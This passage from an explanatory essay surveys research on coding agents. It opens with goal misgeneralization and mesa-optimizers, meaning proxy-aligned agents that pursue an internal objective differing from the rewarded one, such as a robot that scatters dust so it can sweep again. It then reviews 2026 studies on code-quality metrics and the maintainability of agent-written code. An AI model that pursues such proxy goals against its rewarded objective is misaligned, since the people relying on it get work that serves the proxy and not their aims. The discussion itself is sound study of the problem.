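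They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. It differs from gaming a badly chosen measure because the reward here was correct, and the agent did poorly in the test mazes by the same reward used to train it.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, before experiments had demonstrated it. They used the term *mesa-optimizers* for trained models that search for plans serving an internal objective. Such a model is *proxy-aligned* if its objective is a stand-in that tracks the rewarded one during training but may not do so elsewhere.

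This can happen in two main ways. In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the model's own objective brings about the rewarded one. A robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors will clean them, but if it gets the chance, it will also scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. In *instrumental alignment*, the rewarded result is a means to the model's own objective. A robot whose objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor until it finds a potted plant, then vacuum up the soil instead. The key collector resembles the sweeping robot, since collecting keys made it possible to open chests. A coding agent that values tidy code for its own sake would be similar.

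Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour such an agent. Working out how each action serves a distant objective takes computation and can go wrong. Training can do some of this computation in advance by making the model value things that usually help. They compare this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who feels pain avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts. This shortcut helps only while what the agent values stays closely connected to the distant objective.

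The key collector fits this account only partly. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. A network with a simple tendency to move towards keys might behave the same way without searching for plans.

Later research has mainly examined how varied training must be to prevent the problem. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin that earned reward was always at the right-hand end during training. When they moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a separate team, reproduced the failure and reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the variety needed depends on the task. In a maze with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues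 found that the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can fail to correct a habit that is wrong only in rare cases. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one training project in a hundred is about to be scrapped. An agent that tidies the code in every project loses at most 1 on that project, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops when the average is within 0.02 of the best, the habit can survive. If nine in ten real projects are about to be scrapped and the agent loses more than 0.5 by tidying each of them, it loses more than 0.45 on average. The paper's proof shows that this can happen but doesn't show how likely it is.

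They propose looking for training situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, a shortfall called *regret*. If an agent's regret is at most ε in every situation that training could produce, its average regret after deployment is also at most ε, as long as deployment brings only situations of those kinds. In their maze experiments, training methods based on regret reduced the problem but didn't always prevent it. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual situations, so the clinics' company would have to know when tidying is a waste.

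### Whether a key is useful or simply "good"

An agent may fetch a key because it has worked out that the key opens the door, or because it has learned that keys are good. The locked-door test can't distinguish these, because the agent fetches the key either way. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later and is the only way to turn it on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will behave identically.

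As with an agent that writes tests from habit, the difference shows when the means stops being useful and nothing else changes, for example when someone disconnects the lamp and tells the agent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a shortcut designed to be useless. By this standard, GPT-OSS-20B mostly responded to usefulness, since it left the key alone in 83 per cent of runs without a door. It also seems to have had some attraction to keys, however. The agent in the chest game kept collecting keys it could not use.

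An agent that picks up a useless key once may have overlooked that there was no door, rather than learned to value keys for their own sake. To check, an evaluator could ask the agent whether it needs the key, then make the detour to reach it longer. If the agent correctly says no and still makes the long detour, miscalculation is an unlikely explanation. An agent that leaves the useless key alone may still have learned a narrower habit of collecting keys only when it sees a door. The evaluator could test for this by introducing an unfamiliar object, explaining that it opens the door, and seeing whether the agent fetches it, since a learned liking for keys would give the agent no reason to do so.

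## Whether code-quality measures predict later success

A company that rewards an agent for tidy code assumes its tidiness score tracks *maintainability*, or how easily someone can change and extend the code later. Programmers have long believed that tidier code is easier to change, and studies of human programmers give this some support. But code that slows a person down may hardly slow an agent, which reads thousands of lines in seconds and isn't frustrated by badly named functions.

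### What the measures count

*Static measures* come from the text of a program, without running it. The best known is *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function. It equals the number of branches plus one, where a branch is any point at which the code can go one of two ways, such as an `if`, a loop or an `and`. This function chooses how to send a clinic's reminder:

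```python
def reminder_channel(patient):
    if patient.opted_out:
        return None
    if patient.phone and patient.accepts_texts:
        return "text"
    for address in patient.emails:
        if address.verified:
            return "email"
    return "letter"
```

The function has three `if`s, one loop and one `and`, so its complexity is 6. If the company set a limit of 5, the agent could meet it by moving the loop into a separate function. The original function would then have a complexity of 5 and the new one 3, but the program would have one more branch than before.

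*Cognitive complexity* is a variant that also penalises nesting, such as a loop inside an `if`. *Duplication* measures how much of the code repeats other passages, which matters because a programmer who corrects one copy has to find and correct the others. Tools such as SonarQube check code against many rules and issue a *static-analysis warning* for each violation, such as a branch that can never run or old code that has been commented out.

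CodeHealth, a commercial score from the company CodeScene, combines several such signals into a number from 1 to 10. In 2022, Tornhill and Borg reported that files with low scores in 39 commercial codebases took considerably longer to develop and contained more defects, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026). This correlation doesn't show that tidying code helps, because a difficult problem can lead to both complicated code and slow work.

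### The same model on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured maintainability by whether the next change succeeds. Their framework, CodeThread, starts from a benchmark task, such as fixing a bug in a real project. It empties the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs, and a model rewrites them from a description. The same model then attempts the benchmark task twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with the developers' originals. The comparison includes rewritten code only if it passes every test of the existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the benchmark task.

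The researchers drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. They tested four models, which newer ones have since overtaken. The table covers the 406 tasks that allowed a comparison of all four models. It shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks each model solved when it built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
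|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The drop averaged about 5.5 points over all models and tasks. It was largest for refactoring tasks, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at about 4. Agent code did as well or better in four of the sixteen comparisons, but its leads were small. Claude led by one task out of 16 on FeatBench, and GPT-5 led by one task on SWE-bench Multilingual and two on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is also a difference of only two tasks. GLM's 13.1-point drop is more reliable because it amounts to 34 tasks.

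Each model attempted each task only once on each version. Two runs on identical code would sometimes end differently, so a single pair of results is weak evidence. Across all tasks, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The model succeeded only on the human code in 64.3 per cent of these cases and only on the agent code in the other 35.7 per cent. Chance alone would produce a roughly even split, so models were probably less likely to succeed on agent code.

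Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would fail, using the 405 cases with complete data. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds that the failure happens on agent code. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. In the first four rows, the feature is how much the agent's version of the inherited code exceeds the human version on that measure.

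| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Halstead volume (from counts of operators and operands) | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Agent changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| More lines added in the follow-on change | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
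| Task that other models usually solve | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

None of the static measures of the inherited code predicted failure. The intervals are wide, so the regression can't rule out a moderate effect of complexity. The extra lines in the follow-on change did predict failure, but nobody could have measured them beforehand.

The clearest warning sign in the inherited code was a change in how it handles bad input. If a patient has no phone number, for example, the developers' function might stop with an error, while the agent's version returns an empty value and continues. Both versions pass the existing tests, but a later feature that relies on the error will work only with the developers' version. A language model identified these changes, and a human auditor agreed with its classification in 48 of 50 cases. A language model also examined why the agent-code versions had failed, but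 it traced only 20.6 per cent of the failures to such a change and judged 74.4 per cent unrelated, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

### Awkward code or broken code

Even a tidy function behaves differently from the original if it hides an error, so agent code might cause trouble because it is already subtly broken, not because it is hard to work with. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change once on the developers' code and once on code containing their own earlier changes. Five coding systems and two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

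Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code instead of the developers' code, almost the same as the average drop in CodeThread. In 68 per cent of the pairs, however, the agent's code was already failing tests from earlier changes, and agents hardly ever repaired these failures. In such cases they ended with every test passing 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 23.7 per cent when they started the same tasks from the developers' code. They also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often.

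The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. Agents then passed every test in 57.0 per cent of cases when building on their own code and 54.3 per cent when building on the developers' code, excluding tasks that an earlier change had already solved (95 per cent interval for the difference: −0.5 to +6.1 points). The sequences were short, and the developers' version of a typical change touched only 17 lines, so humans had still written most of the surrounding code.

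CodeThread also required the inherited code to pass existing tests, but still found a gap. This may be because its agents rewrote the functions that the next task concerned, so any difference the tests missed was likely to matter. Pan and colleagues had separate tests for the behaviour that each earlier change introduced, which may have caught more of these differences. Neither experiment checked this explanation.

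Among the 619 pairs with sound inherited code, the researchers also tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program it affected. None predicted when the agent's code would hinder the next task, though there were only 36 such cases. But lower cognitive complexity was associated with more cases in which only the agent's code led to success.

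The most consistent predictor of an easier next task was overlap between the functions the earlier change had reached and those the next task needed. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap was associated with 2.2 times the odds that the agent's code helped where the developers' code had not, and with 14 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for). An agent can't measure this overlap in advance because it depends on what comes next, so the clinics' agent has reason to ask about future plans before deciding which part of the program to reorganise.

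### What messy code costs an agent

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of Java and Python programs, trying to vary tidiness without changing behaviour. The programs in each pair passed equivalent tests but differed in SonarQube warnings and complexity. For three private programs, agents made clean code messier, for instance by copying logic and adding dead code. For three public programs, agents cleaned the existing code.

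Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, making 660 trials. It passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1 per cent on messy code. On clean code it read 7.1 per cent fewer tokens, wrote 8.5 per cent fewer, and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited.

The saving depended on the task. The agent read 10.7 per cent fewer tokens on the clean version when a change spanned several modules, but 1.8 per cent more when the work centred on one complicated function or class. Two tasks suggest why. In one program, cleaning had replaced two blocks of several hundred lines with short functions named for what they did. The agent could search for the right function, and it read 35 per cent fewer tokens. In another, cleaning had left the main logic alone but spread the surrounding work over more functions, and the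 agent read 8 per cent more tokens.

The 7 per cent figure is only a rough estimate. Across ten runs on the same code, the highest input token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Of the 27 tasks in which tidiness could matter, 16 used fewer tokens on clean code, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 44 per cent of the time if tidiness made no difference. On six control tasks, where the code was identical in both versions, token use still differed by 3.8 per cent in the opposite direction.

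Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube. They chose the programs and created all the tasks, and the company promotes the result in an article by Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi, *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*. The unchanged pass rate is harder to attribute to this commercial interest, since SonarSource would presumably have preferred an improvement.

The saving is much smaller than the clinics' example assumed, where restructuring took 6 hours and saved 2 of the 10 hours that each later change needed. If restructuring saved 7 per cent of the work, or 0.7 hours, the agent would need nine changes to recover the 6 hours instead of three. The test suite, which took 2 hours and saved 1.5 per change, would be the better choice however many changes followed. If restructuring saved 35 per cent, as on the best task, the agent would recover the time after two changes.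 A company therefore needs to know how much work a particular restructuring is likely to save, and it can't learn that from a count of warnings.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found a similar relation outside constructed pairs. They had agents review and correct 465 sets of changes that other agents had proposed in 246 projects. For each of three models, every extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens. This amounts to roughly 22 to 35 per cent fewer tokens for typical healthy code, which scores 9.7, than for typical unhealthy code, which scores 2.8.

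The researchers registered their main prediction before the analysis, which makes a chance finding less likely. But the relation disappeared when they accounted for file size, which they interpret to mean that unhealthy code costs more because it sits in larger files. If so, the number of lines in each file might predict the cost about as well as the commercial score, and an agent that raised the score without shrinking any files might save nothing. One of the researchers works at CodeScene.

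### Telling agents about complexity as they work

Even a small benefit could justify simplifying code if agents can do it with little extra work while they write. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this with four models. After each turn in which an agent changed code, the harness listed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to reduce it to 6 or less. In control runs, agents received the same general advice about readable code, just as promptly, but no measurements.

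They tracked *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions scoring above 10, which they adapted from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark where agents extend their own programs through three to eight stages. The results on that benchmark were:

| Model | Erosion with advice only | Change with complexity feedback | Change in hidden tests passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | +1.9 |
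| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | +1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.0 |

The feedback removed nearly all erosion but had no detectable effect on tests passed. For Claude Haiku, the general advice alone had already lowered erosion by 0.383, so there was little left to remove. When agents rebuilt 25 Python libraries from their specifications, feedback again lowered erosion for every model, with no detectable effect on correctness.

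Some of the improvement came from moving code around, as in the reminder example. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function used in only one place were still part of the function that called it. For the three models with substantial erosion on SlopCodeBench, only 8 to 18 per cent of the reduction remained. But the total number of branches also fell by 14 to 21 per cent, which splitting functions alone can't achieve. In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs, 17 had divided the code into named parts that could be tested separately. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) summarises research reporting that agents mostly make surface edits, such as renaming variables, when they refactor without a specific target, so precise feedback does seem to produce deeper changes.

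In other runs, the harness also reported changed lines that the agent's tests didn't execute. When agents received both reports, they reworked fewer of the overly complex functions. On the library tasks, for example, the share that DeepSeek reworked fell from 54 to 36 per cent. When agents received only the report on untested lines, erosion on SlopCodeBench rose for three of the four models. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's warning that effort on one measured task can displace effort on another.

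The combined reports may also have made the programs slightly less correct on SlopCodeBench. The agents' test pass rate was 1.7 points lower on average, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1. In a second analysis, the odds of passing a test were 0.82 times those of the control runs.

Chapados and colleagues still expect simpler code to improve correctness eventually. They argue that the programs were too small and the series too short for structure to matter, and that many failures came from misread requirements in code that was already simple. They also say pass rates on SlopCodeBench were near their ceiling, but the control runs passed only 67 to 78 per cent of the hidden tests, which seems to leave some room for improvement. If low complexity helped agents substantially within a few stages, the results should have shown some sign of it.

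### Effort, success and human readers

These experiments varied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. CodeThread changed who had written the code, which changed both its style and its hidden behaviour. The lower success rate on agent code therefore doesn't show that untidy code makes agents fail. When Trivedi and Schmitt changed tidiness but kept behaviour the same, success didn't change. When Chapados and colleagues made agents write simpler code, success didn't detectably change either. Together with the finding about inherited test failures, these results make undetected errors a more likely explanation than untidiness for most of the trouble agents have with agent code.

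The evidence that tidy code reduces an agent's effort is stronger than the evidence that it improves success. An agent can reach the same result in messy code by searching, reading and checking its edits more, so its workload rises before its pass rate falls. This could stop being true if the agent had a tight limit on steps or the program grew too large for it to read. There is some evidence of an effect on success in earlier work by Borg and others, cited by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, in which AI tools broke code less often when they refactored files with high CodeHealth. Refactoring must preserve everything the code does, including behaviour that nobody mentioned, so complicated code may be riskier to refactor than to add a feature to.

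None of the experiments on agents measured how easily a person could take over the code. Patel and colleagues did not test human programmers on agent code because they would have had to recruit too many. People still read agent code, however. At one company, AI tools roughly doubled each engineer's output, and the reviewing load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled, according to a study that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite. A company might reasonably ask for short functions and clear names to help its reviewers. Its final objective would then include code that people can understand, and it should judge the agent's work partly by whether its reviewers understand the code.

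### A test over dozens of changes

Trivedi and Schmitt leave open whether small savings add up over a year or disappear as the code changes. Chapados and colleagues call for a benchmark that compares code written with and without feedback over long series of unseen change requests. An experiment could start with a tidy and an untidy version of one program and give agents the same 40 changes to make to each. A third group could put the effort into tests instead of tidying, since the clinics' agent has to choose between the two. The experimenter would have to include the effort of tidying in the total and, after each new change, rerun the tests for all earlier ones.

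If tidy code reduces work in the long run, it should take more total work than the other versions at first and less by some later point in the series. A steady 7 per cent reduction in the work for each change would add up over time. If the reduction rose from 7 per cent at the fifth change to 30 per cent at the thirtieth, tidiness would be preventing later decay, and short experiments would have underestimated its value.

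Such a series would also average out some of the random variation. If the most expensive of ten runs typically costs 2.5 times as much as the cheapest, the standard deviation is about 30 per cent of the mean. The experimenter would then need around 290 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 7 per cent saving on a single task. Over 30 changes, about ten runs of each version might be enough if luck on one change didn't affect the next. The experiment would probably need more, because a poor early decision stays in the code and affects later changes.

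Agents may not yet be reliable enough to complete a series of 40 changes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested models on tasks that take one codebase through 5 to 15 dependent steps, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved whole tasks in 18.5 per cent of attempts. In a longer series, failures could hide any effect of tidiness. To isolate the effect of structure, the experimenter could repair broken behaviour in every version after each change. A second series without repairs would show what happens in practice.

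An analyst could use the same data to test the score itself, by checking whether a program's complexity or CodeHealth after the fifth change predicts the cost of the next 35, once file size and failing tests are taken into account. If not, the company might do better to reward small files and passing tests. Human programmers could then make the forty-first change to each version, to find out whether the code that cost the least for agents to change is also the easiest for people to change.

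## Whether agents keep their code easy to extend without being told

The clinics' company may ask for text reminders in March without mentioning that more changes will follow. The agent could build the reminders so that other kinds of message are easy to add, or do only what the request needs. Making code easy to extend without being told is a useful propensity, but an agent that lacks it may still be able to plan ahead when it knows what changes are coming.

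In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write programs from scratch and then extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its files from the previous stage, but it sees neither the earlier conversation nor the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure.

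One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. search Python files for exact text or simple text patterns;
2. add JavaScript and C++;
3. search for patterns in the structure of the code;
4. add finer selection rules and automatic corrections;
5. add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can pass the tests at stage 1 whether it scatters Python-specific logic through the program or keeps everything specific to a language in one place. If the logic is scattered, the agent has to find and rewrite it at stage 2, and again at stage 5. Keeping it in one place takes slightly more work at first, but the agent can then add each new language there.

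A stage counts as passed only if the program passes every test for that stage and all earlier ones. GPT 5.5 did best, passing 14.8 per cent of stages, and no model passed every stage of any problem. GPT 5.5 met all the new requirements in 28.1 per cent of stages, but in nearly half of those it failed a test from an earlier stage.

Across the models, the share of programs that passed the tests of a stage's main functions fell from 64.6 per cent at the start to 35.5 per cent at the end, while the cost per stage rose 2.2-fold. Poor structure is one possible cause, but later stages may also be harder, and no run started a later stage from well-structured code for comparison.

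### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They give each function f a mass that depends on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines, SLOC:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

This gives the measure of *erosion* that Chapados and colleagues adapted:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions).

Suppose a search tool has a 49-line function with a complexity of 12 and two helpers, one with 25 lines and a complexity of 4 and the other with 16 lines and a complexity of 3. Their masses are 84, 20 and 12, so erosion is 84/116, or 0.72. If the agent supports another language by adding 15 lines and four branches to the large function, erosion rises to 0.80. If it instead puts the four branches in a new 16-line function, erosion falls to 0.62.

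*Verbosity* measures redundant code:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines).

The researchers wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one program, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

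For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs. Average verbosity was 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of the human projects with enough history to measure. Erosion grew about five times as fast per stage in the agents' programs as per sampled commit in a typical human project.

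The growth rates are only roughly comparable, because a stage adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while a commit may make a minor correction to a large old one. The verbosity rules came partly from patterns the researchers had seen in agents' code, so they may miss wasteful habits that are more common among people, a problem that doesn't affect the difference in erosion.

Erosion hardly predicted whether an agent would succeed at the next stage (correlation −0.018), and the program's total number of lines was a better predictor (−0.212). Erosion predicted the cost of the next stage somewhat better (0.167), but the number of lines was again the stronger predictor (0.502). Gullstrand Heander and colleagues likewise found that file size accounted for the extra cost of unhealthy code. The rise in erosion therefore shows that agents let complexity build up in a few functions, but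 it is weak evidence that they made their own later work harder.

### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues then tried two sets of instructions meant to improve code quality. The "anti-slop" instructions told agents to avoid habits such as huge functions, heavy nesting and needless wrappers. The "plan-first" instructions contained a similar list and told agents to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. The plain instructions asked only for a program that met the specification.

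| Model | Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passed (per cent) | Cost per stage (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2 | 0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2 | 0.73 |
| | plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7 | 0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2 | 0.90 |
| | plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7 | 0.83 |
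| GPT 5.5 | plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8 | 1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2 | 1.68 |
| | plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2 | 1.61 |

The paper gives different figures for the largest improvement. Its abstract reports a reduction of up to a third in both verbosity and erosion, while its summary of results reports a reduction of up to 62.3 per cent in initial erosion. A third is about right for verbosity, but the averages in the table show erosion falling by about 57 per cent for GPT 5.5 with the anti-slop instructions.

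The programs started out better but still deteriorated, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. The one exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop instructions, whose code improved between the first stage and the last.

The quality instructions raised the cost per stage by 12.1 per cent on average. The share of stages passed fell by 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop instructions (the paper also gives 2.3) and by 3.6 with the plan-first ones. Most of the fall came from GPT 5.5, which passed 29 stages with the plain instructions and 18 with the anti-slop ones. Each figure comes from a single run, and one early mistake can make an agent fail every later stage of a problem, so a few errors could account for the difference of 11 stages.

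The instructions may partly explain the continued decline. From the second stage on, the anti-slop version told agents to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages them from reorganising old code. But the plan-first version asked for refactoring at every stage, and the code still got worse.

Other research also suggests that instructions have uneven effects. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared four sets of instructions on two software architectures and found that the size of the effect depended on the architecture. No instruction changed one of the architectures, but an AI reviewer that considered which pieces of code belonged together did. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises one study in which detailed prompting didn't prevent bloated, tightly connected code, and another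 in which giving a model an architecture document helped it follow the intended design, though somebody else had already chosen that design.

### What the agents knew about later stages

An agent can't be blamed for not planning for work it had no reason to expect. SlopCodeBench's plain stage 1 prompt describes meeting the specification as "all you need to do". Neither quality prompt mentions later stages, although both call for documentation that makes the code easy to pick up.

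The specification for the search tool does contain a hint that the program will be extended. Each search rule can include a list of languages, but the only value allowed is "python", so a programmer might well guess that more languages will follow. From stage 2 onwards, the agent also knows that somebody has extended the program at least once, because its task is now to extend existing code, but it still doesn't know whether this is the last extension.

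This uncertainty affects whether preparation is worthwhile. SlopCodeBench problems have 5.4 stages on average, so about 4.4 follow the first. An agent that sees only an even chance of another stage after each one would expect one more in total. In the booking example, that is too few to justify restructuring, even if four more stages then arrived. At the last stage, preparation has no value within the benchmark.

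The results therefore show how agents behave by default, when nobody mentions later work. That matters to the clinics' company, which may not think to mention it either. But the results don't show whether agents would neglect later work if they were told about it. *Multi-step SWE* has a similar limitation, since it gives agents instructions for only one step at a time. Some of its tasks, however, follow public version histories, such as that of the programming language Lua from version 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that has learned this history could predict what comes next.

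Sometimes an agent can hardly foresee the problem. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which an agent and the original developers changed a small Python library in different ways, and both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later code relied on names that the developers' version had made available throughout the module. Those names were undefined in the agent's version, and 8 of 10 tests failed.

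### Carrying out a plan and choosing one

Even an agent that knows more work is coming has to decide what to reorganise. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this decision separately from the ability to carry it out. They collected 100 large refactorings that programmers had made in open-source projects, changing about 92 files on average. For each, they wrote automatic checks for the code patterns the programmers had removed or introduced. An agent's *alignment score* is the share of these checks that its version satisfies, or zero if it fails too many of the project's tests.

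In one set of runs, the agent received a detailed description of the refactoring. In the others, it received only a few words naming an area to improve, 38 characters on average.

| Instructions | GPT-5.2 (per cent) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description | 69.6 | 32.1 |
| Area only, edit directly | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Area only, write a plan first | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Area only, follow the best of several plans | 20.6 | 10.1 |

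In the last row, a language model that had seen the detailed description chose the plan closest to that description. This raised GPT-5.2's score but not Sonnet 4.5's, so GPT-5.2 had sometimes thought of something like the programmers' solution without settling on it. Just asking for a plan nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score, which suggests that part of its difficulty was propensity, since it edited too soon or too little unless told to plan.

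A refactoring can have a low alignment score and still be good. GPT-5.2's direct edits kept the tests passing in 87 per cent of tasks, so its code usually worked but differed from the programmers' version. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses some valid choices, and they don't know how closely another programmer would have matched the original. A fairer estimate of the gap would need several programmers to attempt the same tasks from the same brief instructions.

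But some of the agents' choices were clearly poor. In a sample of attempts, one agent focused on a typo in a class name and ignored the rest of the area. Another added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. The agents also had an easier job in the benchmark than they would in the booking program, because they were told that something needed improving and roughly where. The benchmark didn't include later changes, so it can't show whether the programmers' refactorings saved work.

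### Maintaining a project over many rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stud
ied longer sequences of changes in existing Python projects. The original benchmark has 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later release with 226. In each task, two agents start from an old version of a project and try to reproduce the behaviour of a newer one, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and the other changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

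The benchmark's *EvoScore* gives more weight to later rounds:

e = Σ γⁱa(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ.

Here cᵢ is the code after round i, and a(cᵢ) is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed. This share is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. γ is at least 1, unlike the discount factor in reinforcement learning. Suppose one agent closes 60 per cent of the gap in the first round and then makes no progress for two rounds, while another reaches 20, 60 and 90 per cent. With γ at 1, the first agent scores slightly higher, 0.60 against 0.57. With γ at 2, the second scores 0.71 and the first still scores 0.60.

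Chen and colleagues interpret a model's rise in the rankings at higher γ as a sign that it favours long-term maintainability. The second agent might have spent the first round making later work easier, or it might just have been slow to start, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The figures on broken features are easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

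On the tasks they solved, all 20 models changed fewer lines than the human developers and tended to score worse on the maintainability index, a combined measure that includes complexity. Fifteen followed formatting conventions better than the developers did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models make the smallest change that works and don't put effort into the structure of the code.

But the researchers had told the programming agent to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope of the work. They also forbade it to run tests, which probably contributed to the broken features. The agent could have found out what was coming, because the prompt described the work as incremental and let it read the project's tests, including those for features it had yet to build. However, it would have had to disobey its instructions to prepare for those features.

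### Telling agents about later work

A direct test would give several groups of agents the same first request and vary only what they know about later ones. Researchers could tell one group nothing, a second that five extensions will follow, a third what those extensions are, and a fourth that the company will retire the program next week. If the agents reason from the objective, the second and third groups should prepare more than the first, and the fourth should prepare less. The third group's later changes should also take less work. If they don't, its preparation was misdirected.

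The closest published comparison varies both when agents learn the requirements and how much they must do at once. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models 61 development tasks in two ways. Agents succeeded 40.3 per cent of the time when they received every requirement at the start and had one session to meet them all, and 51.6 per cent of the time when they received the requirements one stage at a time. All 12 models did better with staged requirements.

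This doesn't mean that knowing future requirements is harmful, because the agents with full information also had to build everything at once, while the others could focus on one request at a time and work on the program again with each new one. To isolate the effect of knowledge, the researchers would have had to describe all the requirements at the start but still ask for them one stage at a time. *RoadmapBench* (2026) also gives agents several targets at once, and its best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 39.1 per cent of tasks. A success rate alone can't show whether the agents used their knowledge of one target when working on another.

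Feng and colleagues also examined how many later requirements an agent could have anticipated. Of 147 groups of requirements, 42 followed a direction that earlier requests supported, but only 16 of those were specific enough to build early with little risk. Another 85 depended on information that the user hadn't yet given. An agent that reasons carefully from the first request would therefore miss most later requirements, so asking the user becomes more valuable. The agent could still choose a structure that makes many kinds of change easier, as it could in the search tool without knowing which languages would be added.

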